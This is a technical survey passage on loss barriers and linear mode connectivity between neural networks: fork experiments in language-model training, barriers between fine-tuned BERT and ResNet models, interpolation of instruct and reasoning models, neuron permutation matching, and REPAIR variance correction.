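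### Forks in language-model training

Language models suit the fork experiment because their developers save many checkpoints, but training several copies to completion is expensive. In *Trajectory Soup*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) forked language models at the start of mid-training, a stage between pretraining and final tuning that develops specialized skills such as reasoning. They changed one or more settings in each branch, such as the data order, learning rate, batch size or optimizer, and kept only branches whose training loss stayed within 1% of the original run's.

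They averaged checkpoints within each branch, then interpolated between the averages of two branches. The best point on the line had a lower validation loss than either average, even though the branches' main directions of movement overlapped only weakly. This result is weaker evidence about stability to SGD noise, because averaging had already removed much of the noise within each branch. All the branches also started from the same pretrained checkpoint, so the comparison cannot show when in pretraining such merging first becomes possible.

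In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) varied the fork point during pretraining. They trained small models, with up to 170 million weights, to predict text one byte at a time, and forked them after 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% and 62.5% of training. Each branch saw the same remaining data as its parent, but in a different order. They measured how much the final models' predictions differed and did not interpolate between the models.

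Their measure, the geometric spread, is the average loss of the individual models minus the loss of their pooled predictions. To pool the predictions, one averages the models' log-probabilities and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. For two models that assign probabilities q₁(y) and q₂(y) to each possible next byte y, the spread is the average over contexts of

−log Σ_y √(q₁(y)q₂(y)).

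The spread is zero when the models give identical probabilities. If there are only two possible bytes, and one model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the other gives 0.6 and 0.4, the spread is about 0.025.

The next table shows the spread between parent and branch as a share of the spread between two models trained from different initial weights. The ranges cover the five larger model sizes.

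| Training shared before the fork | Share of independent spread that remains |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 89.9–94.9% |
| 2.5% | 83.0–88.5% |
| 12.5% | 65.9–70.0% |
| 62.5% | 24.7–38.3% |

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fit a simple curve to results of this kind on recent web text. The share of the spread that disappears is about 0.857(b/T)^0.445, where b is the amount of training before the fork and T is the total. This is close to a square root, and a fork halfway through would remove about 63% of the spread. The curve can only be approximate, since it would leave 14% of the spread between models that shared all of their training. Each entry also rests on one parent and one branch per model size. In the smallest model, the branch with the earliest fork differed from its parent slightly more than two independent models differed from each other, which gives a rough indication of the noise.

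The decline is gradual, with no sign that the outcome is suddenly settled at some point. This is consistent with barriers disappearing early in image classifiers, because spread and barriers are different quantities. In the two-weight network, the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) make identical predictions, so their spread is zero, but there is a barrier between them. Two logistic regressions can make very different predictions with no barrier between them, because their loss is convex.

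The experiment adds a measure of how much diversity is left after a fork, which matters to anyone who wants to combine the predictions of several models without training each one from the start. It also shows that branches that fork later finish with weights more like their parent's. The correlation between the final weights of parent and branch was 0.37 to 0.58 for the earliest fork and 0.94 to 0.97 for the latest. Neither result gives the loss on the line between the models, but it could be measured without further training by interpolating between the final weights of each parent and its branches.

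## Comparing models fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint

Fine-tuning one pretrained model twice is a fork experiment with a very late fork. In one experiment by Kwok and colleagues, a BERT model pretrained for 2 million steps needed only about 2,500 more to learn QNLI, a task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. Two fine-tuned copies therefore share 99.9% of their training steps. Image classifiers become stable to SGD noise much earlier in training, so we might expect almost no barrier between the copies.

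This prediction does not account for the loss surface changing when fine-tuning starts. Fine-tuning usually also adds an output layer with random weights and raises the learning rate again.

A toy example shows how the prediction can fail. Suppose pretraining minimizes θ² and fine-tuning minimizes (θ²−1)², which has minima at −1 and 1. Pretraining moves every run toward 0, which is a local maximum of the fine-tuning loss. The longer pretraining lasts, the smaller the perturbation needed to send two copies to different minima.

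### Image classifiers stay connected

The earliest evidence matched the simple prediction. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick sketches, with 50,000 training images of each. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on each dataset from random weights. Their ResNet-50 has no batch normalization, so interpolating between models doesn't require recomputing any statistics.

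Two fine-tuned networks had no barrier between them on any of the datasets, in either loss or accuracy. Some networks on the line between them performed slightly better than both endpoints. Networks trained from scratch had clear barriers between them, which were only slightly smaller when both runs started from the same random weights.

The fine-tuned networks were also closer together in weight space.

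| Dataset | Distance between fine-tuned networks | Distance between networks trained from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 |
| Photographs | 193 | 815 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 |
| Sketches | 219 | 777 |

Distance alone is unlikely to explain the X-ray result, because the pair trained from scratch had a barrier even though it was only about a quarter further apart than the fine-tuned pair.

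Neyshabur and colleagues extended the lines beyond the fine-tuned networks to find the edges of the low-loss region. For photographs, the average test error inside the region was 21.1%, and a typical point differed from this by at most 0.38 percentage points. The fine-tuned networks were near the edge of the region, which may be why some of the networks between them did better.

They also fine-tuned from earlier pretraining checkpoints. Accuracy on sketches stopped improving after about pretraining epoch 10, while accuracy on photographs and clip art improved until about epoch 60. They suggest that these plateaus begin when pretraining enters its final basin. This is plausible, but accuracy after fine-tuning can level off for other reasons. Measuring barriers between networks fine-tuned from different checkpoints would test the explanation more directly.

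### Text classifiers can split into groups

Juneja and colleagues found that text classifiers fine-tuned from the same model can have large barriers between them. They compared 248 copies of BERT on three tasks:

- **MNLI (100 copies):** does one sentence follow from another?
- **QQP (100 copies):** do two questions ask the same thing?
- **CoLA (48 copies):** is a sentence grammatical?

The copies for each task started from the same pretrained weights and used the same settings. On MNLI and QQP they differed in data order and in the random initial weights of the output layer, while on CoLA they differed only in data order.

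Each task also has a diagnostic dataset that exposes shortcuts. For MNLI, the researchers mainly used the part of HANS that tests for reliance on word overlap. It contains pairs such as "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge", which share all their words although neither implies the other. The diagnostic set for QQP has questions with rearranged words, and the one for CoLA has sentences from linguistics papers that the training set does not cover.

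Juneja and colleagues first interpolated between pairs of MNLI models drawn from the five best and five worst on the word-overlap test. The best models were connected to each other, and so were the worst, but there was a barrier between the two sets. This barrier was in the loss on ordinary MNLI examples, which both sets handle well.

They then grouped the models without using the diagnostic scores. They measured the convexity gap between every pair of models and used the gaps as distances in spectral clustering, which puts nearby points in the same group. On MNLI, 12 of the 100 models formed a separate group.

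| Task and score | Larger group: ordinary data | Larger group: diagnostic data | Smaller group: ordinary data | Smaller group: diagnostic data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4% | 30.1% | 83.9% | 9.6% |
| QQP, F1 | 0.879 | 0.436 | 0.872 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, Matthews correlation | 0.601 | 0.537 | 0.600 | 0.576 |

F1 combines the share of true duplicates that a model finds with the share of its reported duplicates that are correct. Matthews correlation is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

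The MNLI result is the strongest. The groups are almost equally accurate on ordinary data, but the larger group is three times as accurate on the diagnostic pairs. It still gets about 70% of them wrong, and it tends to do worse than the smaller group on another part of HANS, which tests whether models assume that a sentence implies every grammatical phrase inside it. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the smaller group treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words, while the larger group uses shortcuts based on grammar.

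The other two tasks give weaker evidence for a link between groups and strategies. On QQP, the groups differ only slightly on the diagnostic data, and ordinary performance predicts the convexity gaps better than diagnostic performance does. The groups may therefore differ in general quality, or in something the diagnostic data doesn't test. On CoLA, the smaller group contains only one model.

Juneja and colleagues repeated the clustering at three stages of fine-tuning on QQP, and the groups did not merge as fine-tuning continued. Models near the boundary sometimes moved into the larger group, and those near the center of either group moved closer to that center.

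The results depended on the pretrained model and the fine-tuning procedure. Models fine-tuned from RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size and didn't form clear groups. With BERT, training the output layer alone before the rest of the network greatly reduced the convexity gaps. Training only that layer is a convex problem, so every run should begin full fine-tuning from nearly the same place. Random initialization of the output layer can't be the whole explanation, though, because the CoLA outlier appeared when only data order varied.

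### Do text and images really differ?

Juneja and colleagues suggest that grammar forces a text model to use the structure of a whole sentence, while an image classifier can often rely on local textures. They offer this as a possible explanation and don't test it.

The number of pairs compared may also matter. If 12 of every 100 models belong to a separate group, two models chosen at random fall in different groups only 21% of the time. Neyshabur and colleagues compared two fine-tuned runs on each of four datasets. If image classifiers split in the same proportion, there is a 38% chance that none of four independent pairs would contain models from different groups. Their results show that fine-tuned image classifiers can be connected, but they can't rule out occasional outliers.

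### When more pretraining raises the barrier

Kwok and colleagues also applied their spawn-and-perturb method to fine-tuning, with a single controlled change to the weights of one copy.

Image classifiers behaved as expected from the late-fork argument. The researchers pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for 75,000 steps, then fine-tuned it on the other dataset for 20,000 steps. When fine-tuning started from a checkpoint 0.24% of the way through pretraining, the barriers resembled those in ordinary training. The barriers nearly disappeared when fine-tuning started from late checkpoints, except after the largest perturbations. Transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 was more stable than the reverse.

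Language models did not follow this pattern consistently. MultiBERT is a set of BERT models with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned its checkpoints from steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 on five language tasks. Perturbations early in fine-tuning always produced higher barriers than late ones, but starting from a later pretraining checkpoint did not always lower the barriers. On QNLI and RTE (a smaller task about whether one sentence implies another), barriers were highest when fine-tuning started from the final checkpoint.

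In OLMo-1B, too, later pretraining checkpoints led to higher barriers after fine-tuning. The researchers compared checkpoints taken after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, fine-tuning each on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. An image transformer with an additional training stage on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as a version without it, but that comparison can't isolate the effect of training length because the extra stage also used different data.

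Kwok and colleagues speculate that the final MultiBERT checkpoint had overfit its pretraining data, which could make it sensitive to perturbations. They point to its lower accuracy on QNLI and RTE before fine-tuning:

| Pretraining steps | QNLI before | QNLI after | RTE before | RTE after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 54% | 84% | 53% | 64% |
| 200,000 | 52% | 89% | 53% | 64% |
| 2,000,000 | 44% | 91% | 47% | 66% |

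This is weak evidence for overfitting. Both tasks have two possible answers, and the models had not learned either task before fine-tuning, so small differences around 50% mean little. After fine-tuning, the final checkpoint was the most accurate on all five tasks. The toy example also shows that longer pretraining can reduce stability without overfitting, by ending near a ridge in the new loss. Nobody has established which explanation is right for MultiBERT or OLMo.

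### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Developers often release several models trained from one base language model, such as an instruction-tuned model that answers directly and a reasoning model that first writes out a long chain of steps. In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) interpolated between such models to control how much reasoning they do. They tested the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-4B, and a second pair, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

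The table gives average accuracy on five math benchmarks, with α = 1 at the reasoning model.

| α | Qwen3-4B pair | 7B pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 78.4% | 34.6% |
| 0.3 | 81.0% | 52.0% |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 57.6% |
| 0.7 | 89.9% | 66.2% |
| 1 | 88.2% | 67.3% |

At α = 0.7, the Qwen3 blend was more accurate than either parent and generated 27% fewer tokens than the reasoning model. Average accuracy was never more than 0.4 points below the straight line between the parents' accuracies at the values of α tested.

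The average hides one large drop, on the AIME 2024 competition problems, where the midpoint of the 7B pair scored 20.0%, compared with a mean of 31.7% for its parents. This would be an error barrier of nearly 12 points, but the estimate is noisy because the benchmark has only 30 problems.

Yang and colleagues go further and say that the models satisfy linear mode connectivity. They infer this from three arguments and do not report the loss along the line between the models. None of the arguments can replace that measurement.

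They note that the two models' weights have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.99 still differ by 14% of that length, and whether this difference matters depends on the curvature of the loss in that direction. They also observe that the models' internal representations change continuously with α, but a network's outputs change continuously along any line in weight space, including one that crosses a high barrier.

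In their theoretical argument, they present the findings of Neyshabur and colleagues as a theorem that all models fine-tuned from one checkpoint share a basin. But those findings came from experiments on ResNet-50, and the BERT groups are counterexamples to the general claim. The proof also assumes that the basin is approximately convex, which is most of what they need to prove.

One could measure the barrier by computing next-token loss at every α on held-out answers in each model's style. Two sets of text are necessary because the models learned to produce different kinds of output.

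In *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive movie reviews and another on negative ones, then interpolated between their weights. The generated text grew steadily more positive along the line from the negative model to the positive one, while its perplexity under a larger model, GPT-2 XL, stayed stable. This perplexity measures how well GPT-2 XL predicts the generated text, so it can't reveal a barrier in the interpolated model's own loss.

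Rofin and colleagues also computed test loss on both kinds of review for about 400 combinations of the form

θ₀ + a(θ₊ − θ₀) + b(θ₋ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the pretrained model and θ₊ and θ₋ are the two fine-tuned ones. Loss was lowest near a + b = 1, which is the line through the fine-tuned models. This is direct evidence of low loss on both datasets, but the grid points were about 0.4 apart, so a narrow hump could have gone unnoticed.

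### When averaging is safe

A low barrier limits how much damage averaging can do. If two models have a chord-baseline barrier of B, then

L(½θ₁ + ½θ₂) ≤ ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)] + B.

This bound is relative to the mean loss of the two models, so the averaged model can still be worse than the better of the two. For example, two models with losses of 0.30 and 0.40 can have no barrier between them and still produce an averaged model with a loss of 0.35. In *Model soups*, the uniform average of 72 CLIP models was slightly less accurate than the best of them.

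Averaging many models requires a stronger condition. Juneja and colleagues call a convex region an ε-convex basin if every weighted average within it satisfies

L(Σ c_k θ_k) ≤ ε + Σ c_k L(θ_k),

where the coefficients c_k are nonnegative and sum to 1. Low barriers between all pairs are necessary for this but not sufficient, because the loss can be higher in the middle of a triangle than along its sides. When Juneja and colleagues plotted the loss on planes through three MNLI models, they saw a central rise even when all three came from the same group, though it was smaller than in a mixed triangle.

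The final average therefore needs its own test. Wortsman and colleagues describe a greedy method that adds one model at a time to the average and keeps it only if accuracy on held-out data doesn't fall. This method can leave out a model separated from the rest by a barrier. In their experiments, averaging helped less in text classification than in image classification, and Juneja and colleagues suggest that barriers between groups of models may be the reason.

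### Models tuned on different tasks

When two models were tuned on different tasks, a zero barrier no longer means that their average is useful. Suppose one model learned task A, the other learned task B, and the losses along the line are

L_A = 2α² and L_B = 0.2(1−α)².

Both losses are convex, so the chord-baseline barrier is zero on each task. But the equal average has a loss 0.50 higher than the task A specialist's on task A, and 0.05 higher than the task B specialist's on task B. A quarter of the way from the task A specialist to the task B specialist, the increases are about 0.13 and 0.11, which may be a better compromise.

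The chord baseline misses the damage because one of its endpoints is the loss of the other task's specialist, which is a poor reference for this task. For merging, it is more useful to report L_A(θ_α) − L_A(θ_A) and L_B(θ_α) − L_B(θ_B) separately at the same α. Averaging the two losses can hide a large failure on one task when the loss on the other is small.

Crisostomi treats merging across tasks as a separate problem for a similar reason. Each specialist differs from the pretrained model by a task vector, θ_A − θ₀ or θ_B − θ₀, and adding these vectors can make one task's changes interfere with the other's. Many merging methods are designed to reduce this interference before combining the vectors.

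If task A has ten labels and task B has fifty, their output layers have different shapes and can't be interpolated. The usual solution is to interpolate the rest of the network and test it with each task's own output layer.

Neyshabur and colleagues avoided this problem because their photographs, clip art and sketches all have the same 345 labels. When they interpolated between networks tuned on different image types, accuracy was often higher in the middle than at the ends, and they concluded that all the networks share one basin. However, the line between the networks tuned on photographs and clip art is the only one they tested on both of its endpoints' datasets. They tested the lines involving a sketch-tuned network on photographs or clip art but never on sketches, so the results don't show how much of its original ability on sketches that network lost.

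## Matching neurons before interpolating

Part of the barrier between independently trained networks comes from the arbitrary order of their neurons. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's before interpolating removes this part, and in wide enough networks can remove nearly all of the barrier.

### A barrier between identical functions

Let network A have one input x and two hidden neurons. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative numbers to zero. The input weights and output weights are both (1, −1), so the network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

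Network B is network A with its two neurons swapped. Its input and output weights are both (−1, 1), and it also computes x. On the line between them, the input and output weights are both (1−2α, −(1−2α)), which gives the output

(1−2α)²x.

At the midpoint every weight is zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. If the correct output is x and the inputs have a mean square of 1, the squared error along the line is 16α²(1−α)², the same curve as in the two-weight network. The barrier has height 1, although the two endpoints give the same output for every input. Swapping B's neurons back turns B into A and removes the barrier.

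The same reordering works in any hidden layer. Suppose a layer computes σ(Wx + b), where σ acts on each neuron separately, and the next layer multiplies the result by V. For any permutation matrix P,

VPᵀσ(PWx + Pb) = Vσ(Wx + b).

A layer with n different neurons has n! orderings, all of which give the same function at different points in weight space. Three hidden layers of 512 neurons have roughly 10^3500 orderings, and Ainsworth and colleagues put the number for ResNet-50 at about 10^55109. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that common random initializations favor none of these orderings and gradient-based training treats them all alike. So even if two runs learned exactly the same features, they would almost never store them in the same order.

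In convolutional networks, matching reorders whole channels. Residual networks are more constrained because they repeatedly add layers' outputs to a shared stream. All layers that feed the same stream must use the same permutation, or the sums would mix different channels.

### Three matching methods

Ainsworth and colleagues describe three ways to find a good ordering without trying them all.

Activation matching pairs neurons that respond alike. It runs both networks on the same training examples, records every neuron's output and chooses the permutation that minimizes the squared difference between paired neurons' outputs. This is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly. Pairing the most similar neurons first can give a worse total. Suppose A's neurons 1 and 2 have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to B's first neuron, and 0.8 and 0.1 to its second. Taking the best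 single pair first gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, while the best assignment gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Each layer is a separate problem, so the method needs only one pass over all or part of the data.

Weight matching uses no data. It looks for the permutation that brings B's weights as close as possible to A's. This is harder because reordering one layer also reorders the inputs to the next, so the best choice for each layer depends on its neighbors. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that with more than two layers of weights the problem is NP-hard, and that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution within a constant factor of the best. Their practical algorithm works as follows:

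1. Start with B's neurons in their existing order.
2. Pick a hidden layer ℓ and hold the permutations of all other layers fixed.
3. Compute the similarity of every pair of neurons from both their incoming and outgoing weights: W_ℓ^A P_{ℓ−1}(W_ℓ^B)ᵀ + (W_{ℓ+1}^A)ᵀP_{ℓ+1}W_{ℓ+1}^B.
4. Solve the assignment problem for that matrix and update P_ℓ.
5. Go through the layers in random order until nothing changes.

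The algorithm always stops, but it may stop at an ordering that is only locally best. In a handful of tests, Ainsworth and colleagues randomly reordered a network's neurons, and the algorithm recovered the exact permutation in three or four passes. These tests were easy because a perfect match existed.

The straight-through method minimizes the loss at the midpoint directly. A permutation can't change gradually, so the method trains an unrestricted copy of B's weights. At each step it finds the reordering of B closest to this copy, averages that reordering with A and computes the loss. It then applies the gradient to the unrestricted copy, as if the copy itself had been averaged with A.

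| Method | Input besides the two networks | Quantity it minimizes | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation matching | A sample of training data | Difference between paired neurons' outputs | About one pass over the data |
| Weight matching | None | Distance between the weights | 3 seconds for a small network, 33 for ResNet-50, 194 for a ResNet-20 of 32 times standard width |
| Straight-through | Training data and labels | Loss at the midpoint | A training run with repeated matching |

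Ainsworth and colleagues found that the straight-through method gave the lowest barriers. Weight matching was nearly as good and much faster, so it is a sensible default.

Matching neurons by their outgoing as well as their incoming weights makes a large difference. Suppose both networks have two first-layer neurons with almost identical input weights, but A's output uses only the first neuron and B's uses only the second. A method that works forward from the input, using only incoming weights, can pair the wrong neurons and produce a midpoint with half the correct output. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Ainsworth and colleagues' merged network reached 51% accuracy after repeated passes of the algorithm, but only about 7% after one pass.

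### Why weight matching works

*Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* reports measurements against the natural explanation that matching lowers the barrier by moving the two networks closer together. The table shows the distance between the two networks before and after matching, along with the midpoint barrier and the barrier that the second-order formula predicts when gradients are included. VGG-11 was widened to 4 times its standard width and ResNet-20 to 16 times.

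| Network and dataset | Distance before | Distance after | Predicted barrier | Measured barrier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 2.96 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 7.52 | 0.17 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 121.9 | 100.0 | 0.93 | −0.18 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 81.2 | 64.8 | 0.04 | −0.03 |

Matching shortened the distance by only 7% for ResNet-20. If curvature along the line stayed the same, the second-order formula would predict a barrier about 14% lower, which is far too little to explain the measured drop. Recomputing normalization statistics also lowered the measured barriers for the two CIFAR-10 networks, and the formula does not account for this. But the formula also fails for the Fashion-MNIST network, which has no normalization layers.

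The paper's alternative explanation relies on the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions. Each pair has a singular value, the factor by which the matrix scales inputs in that direction. Independently trained networks had nearly the same singular values in their hidden layers but different directions. Reordering neurons can change the directions but not the singular values.

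Minimizing the distance is equivalent to maximizing the agreement between the two networks' singular directions, with each pair weighted by the product of its singular values. Weight matching therefore mostly aligns the directions with the largest singular values. Hidden activations also lie mainly along these directions, so the matched layers can produce similar outputs for typical inputs even though most of their weights still differ.

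The strongest directions of the matched VGG-11 and ResNet-20 networks were far from fully aligned, scoring at most about 0.2 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical directions. Activation matching produced a similar pattern. With the straight-through method, however, ResNet-20 pairs scored 0.013 and were no closer together than before matching, yet their average barrier was 0.12. Aligning the strongest directions may therefore explain how weight matching succeeds, but it isn't necessary for a low barrier.

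This difference affects merges of three or more networks. Matching networks B and C separately to A by weight matching also partly aligned B with C, and left a lower barrier between them than the straight-through method did. The straight-through method chooses a permutation to lower the loss on one line, so that permutation is less certain to lower the loss on other lines.

### Width and training time

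Ainsworth and colleagues used weight matching to achieve the first zero-barrier connection between independently trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, but this required unusually wide networks. At standard width, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 still had clear barriers after matching, and these fell as the networks got wider. Ito and colleagues put the widths needed at about 32 times the standard for ResNet-20 and 4 times for VGG-16. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier between two ResNet-50 networks of standard width by 67% but did not remove it.

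Matching also worked poorly early in training. When Ainsworth and colleagues matched fully connected networks at different epochs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, linear connectivity appeared only gradually. But they mention concurrent work in which a permutation found at the end of training also connected the networks' initial weights. Suitable permutations can therefore exist at initialization even when matching methods fail to find them. The methods presumably fail because the neurons do not yet have distinct roles.

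Ainsworth and colleagues list other failures:

- VGG networks trained on MNIST;
- fully connected MNIST networks trained with too low a learning rate under SGD or too high a rate under Adam;
- ConvNeXt, a convolutional architecture with few permutation symmetries.

A failed match is weak evidence that no good ordering exists, because there are usually too many orderings to check. But some barriers survive every permutation. Ainsworth and colleagues built two small networks that classify points by checking two coordinates. One checks the first coordinate in its first layer and the second coordinate in its second layer, while the other does the reverse. Each network has two neurons per layer, so there are four possible reorderings. None removes the barrier, because permutations can move a feature within a layer but not to another layer.

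### Low barriers without matching

The very wide networks of Ito and colleagues had low barriers without any matching. In three of their four settings, weight matching raised the average accuracy barrier. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 it rose from 2.7 to 5.1 points, and for VGG-11 from 1.3 to 7.0. These averages cover only three merges each and vary a lot, but they show no sign that matching helped. Randomly reordering the neurons before averaging did no serious harm.

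Their explanation is almost the opposite of alignment. In these networks, each layer of one network responds very weakly to the other network's hidden activations. The averaged network can therefore carry both computations at once with little interference. Without biases or normalization, each layer halves both signals at the midpoint, so the output after L layers is

(½)^L [f(x; θ₁) + f(x; θ₂)].

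For four layers, this is one-eighth of the average of the two networks' outputs. The averaged network makes the same predictions as an ensemble, but its scores are too small, which explains why Ito and colleagues had to rescale them to lower the loss barrier.

The effect depends on strong weight decay, which leaves each network using relatively few directions in each layer. Ito and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.003. When they lowered it to 0.0001, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 again had large barriers. So unless the barrier between two wide, strongly regularized networks was high before matching, a low barrier afterward is not evidence that matching worked.

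Another option is to design the network so that its neurons are not interchangeable. Bürgin and colleagues study layers that replace the trainable weights W with F + D ⊙ W, where F and D are fixed arrays and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. One version fixes a different set of weights for each neuron, so swapping two neurons generally changes the function. This sometimes gives linear connectivity without matching.

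Bürgin and colleagues attribute the failures to the data. A neuron that doesn't receive one pixel as input may recover its value from correlated pixels and so take over another neuron's role. Whether this happens depends on how much larger the neuron's weights must become, since training tends to favor small weights. If they need to grow only a little, different runs can still assign the same feature to different neurons.

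### Variance collapse

Even well-matched neurons respond somewhat differently, and averaging their weights weakens the signal. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, call the resulting problem variance collapse. Let X₁ and X₂ be the inputs to the activation function of a first-layer neuron in the two networks. In the interpolated network this input is (1−α)X₁ + αX₂. If X₁ and X₂ have equal variance and correlation ρ, the variance at the midpoint is

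Var(X_½) = ½(1 + ρ)Var(X₁).

Jordan and colleagues found that matched neurons typically have a correlation of about 0.4, which makes the variance at the midpoint 30% lower than in the original networks. In the two-neuron example, the unmatched neurons have a correlation of −1, so the variance at the midpoint is zero.

The formula is exact only for the first layer, but the loss of variance tends to compound with depth. If every layer lost 30%, less than 3% of the variance would remain after ten layers. Jordan and colleagues found almost no variance left by the end of a fully connected network with 35 layers, and in VGG and ResNet-50 the variance fell more than tenfold. The last layers then produce nearly the same output for every image, so the network can't distinguish them.

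### Recomputing BatchNorm statistics

During training, batch normalization (BatchNorm) uses each batch's own mean and variance, which would correct such changes in scale, but during evaluation it normally uses running averages stored in the checkpoint. Interpolating these averages along with the weights gives the wrong statistics for the interpolated network. If both endpoints have a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.4, the interpolated running variance is also 1, but the actual variance at the midpoint is 0.7.

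The actual variance also depends on α. In this example it is about 0.89 at α = 0.1 and 0.78 at α = 0.25. Each grid point therefore needs its own statistics, recomputed by running training data through the network at that point. For ResNet-50, *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* used 50,000 random ImageNet training images.

Layer normalization (LayerNorm) computes its statistics separately for each example and stores none, so it can limit the collapse automatically. This explains why earlier work found a barrier of 16 percentage points between matched ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, while Ainsworth and colleagues found none for wide ResNets. Jordan and colleagues noticed that those wide ResNets used LayerNorm instead of BatchNorm. In their own ResNet-20 experiments, the switch to LayerNorm lowered the accuracy of the trained networks from 93.6% to 92.4%.

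### How REPAIR corrects the activations

REPAIR, the method of Jordan and colleagues, extends the idea of recomputing statistics to networks with any kind of normalization, or none. For every chosen channel it sets two targets:

- the mean should be (1−α)E[X₁] + αE[X₂];
- the standard deviation should be (1−α)std(X₁) + α·std(X₂).

The method first measures these quantities in the two original networks. It then inserts a temporary BatchNorm layer after each chosen channel of the interpolated network, with its scale and shift set to the targets. About 5,000 training examples are enough to estimate each channel's actual statistics. Finally, the method freezes the correction and folds it into the weights and biases of the preceding layer, which restores the original architecture.

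The table gives midpoint accuracy for matched pairs.

| Network | Dataset | Before REPAIR | After REPAIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times standard width, BatchNorm | CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times standard width, LayerNorm | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | Below 1% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Below 1% | 56.5% |
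| ResNet-50, double width | ImageNet | Below 1% | 64.2% |

The trained ResNet-18 networks reach 95.5% on CIFAR-10, so REPAIR leaves a barrier of only about 1.5 points. On the harder ImageNet dataset, ResNet-50 still has a barrier of 20.1 points after REPAIR, and the double-width version has one of 12.9. Variance collapse, which REPAIR corrects, accounts for most of the accuracy lost when interpolating these networks.

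For VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers, the barrier grew with depth before the REPAIR correction and was small and roughly constant afterward.

A version of REPAIR that takes less compute calculates the correction from the variances and covariance of matched neurons in the original networks, without running the interpolated one. If their correlation is 0.4, it multiplies the midpoint activations by 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. On MNIST, this kept matched fully connected networks of up to 27 layers above 90% accuracy at the midpoint, compared with 6 layers without a correction. This approximation was not accurate enough for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

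### Is a repaired network still on the line?

For a network with BatchNorm after every convolution, correcting only the convolution outputs is equivalent to recomputing the BatchNorm statistics, which leaves the trained weights unchanged. Since the weights and the training data determine the statistics, one can reasonably treat the resulting loss as the loss at the original point on the line. With this restricted correction, ResNet-50 had a midpoint accuracy of 53.2% on ImageNet, close to the 51% that Ainsworth and colleagues got when they also recomputed the statistics.

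The full version of REPAIR also corrects the outputs of residual blocks, which raised the accuracy to 56.5%. In networks without BatchNorm, every correction has to change the weights or add to the architecture. Multiplying a layer's midpoint weights by 1.2 generally moves the network off the line. The factor shrinks toward 1 at the endpoints, so the repaired networks trace a curve between them. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that their rescaling goes beyond strict linear interpolation between permuted networks.

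This hardly matters to someone who wants a usable merged network. But a low barrier after full REPAIR is evidence of an easily computed curved path and does not establish that the straight line has low loss. Papers should therefore report both the barrier after only recomputing the statistics and the barrier after full REPAIR.

### Small gains near the endpoints

Kiss and colleagues named the small rise in accuracy near either end of a line between matched networks BUMP, for "Brief Unexpected Mid-Interpolation Peak". They compared 50 pairs of ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of three widths and chose the interpolation coefficients on training data. The table gives the average change in test accuracy, in percentage points, for a short move toward different targets.

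| Target | 4 times standard width | 8 times | 16 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched network | +0.053 | +0.118 | +0.181 |
| Unmatched network | −0.041 | −0.041 | −0.073 |
| Random point | −0.009 | −0.012 | −0.002 |
| Matched network with random reflections | −0.081 | −0.094 | −0.077 |

The random point was as far from the starting network as the matched one. For the last row, Kiss and colleagues took each weight of the matched network and, with probability one-half, reflected it to the opposite side of the starting network's weight. This kept the distance in every coordinate the same, but the gain disappeared. The improvement therefore depends on moving toward a trained network whose neurons are in the right order, rather than on adding a small disturbance. The networks used LayerNorm, so recomputed BatchNorm statistics can't explain the improvement either.

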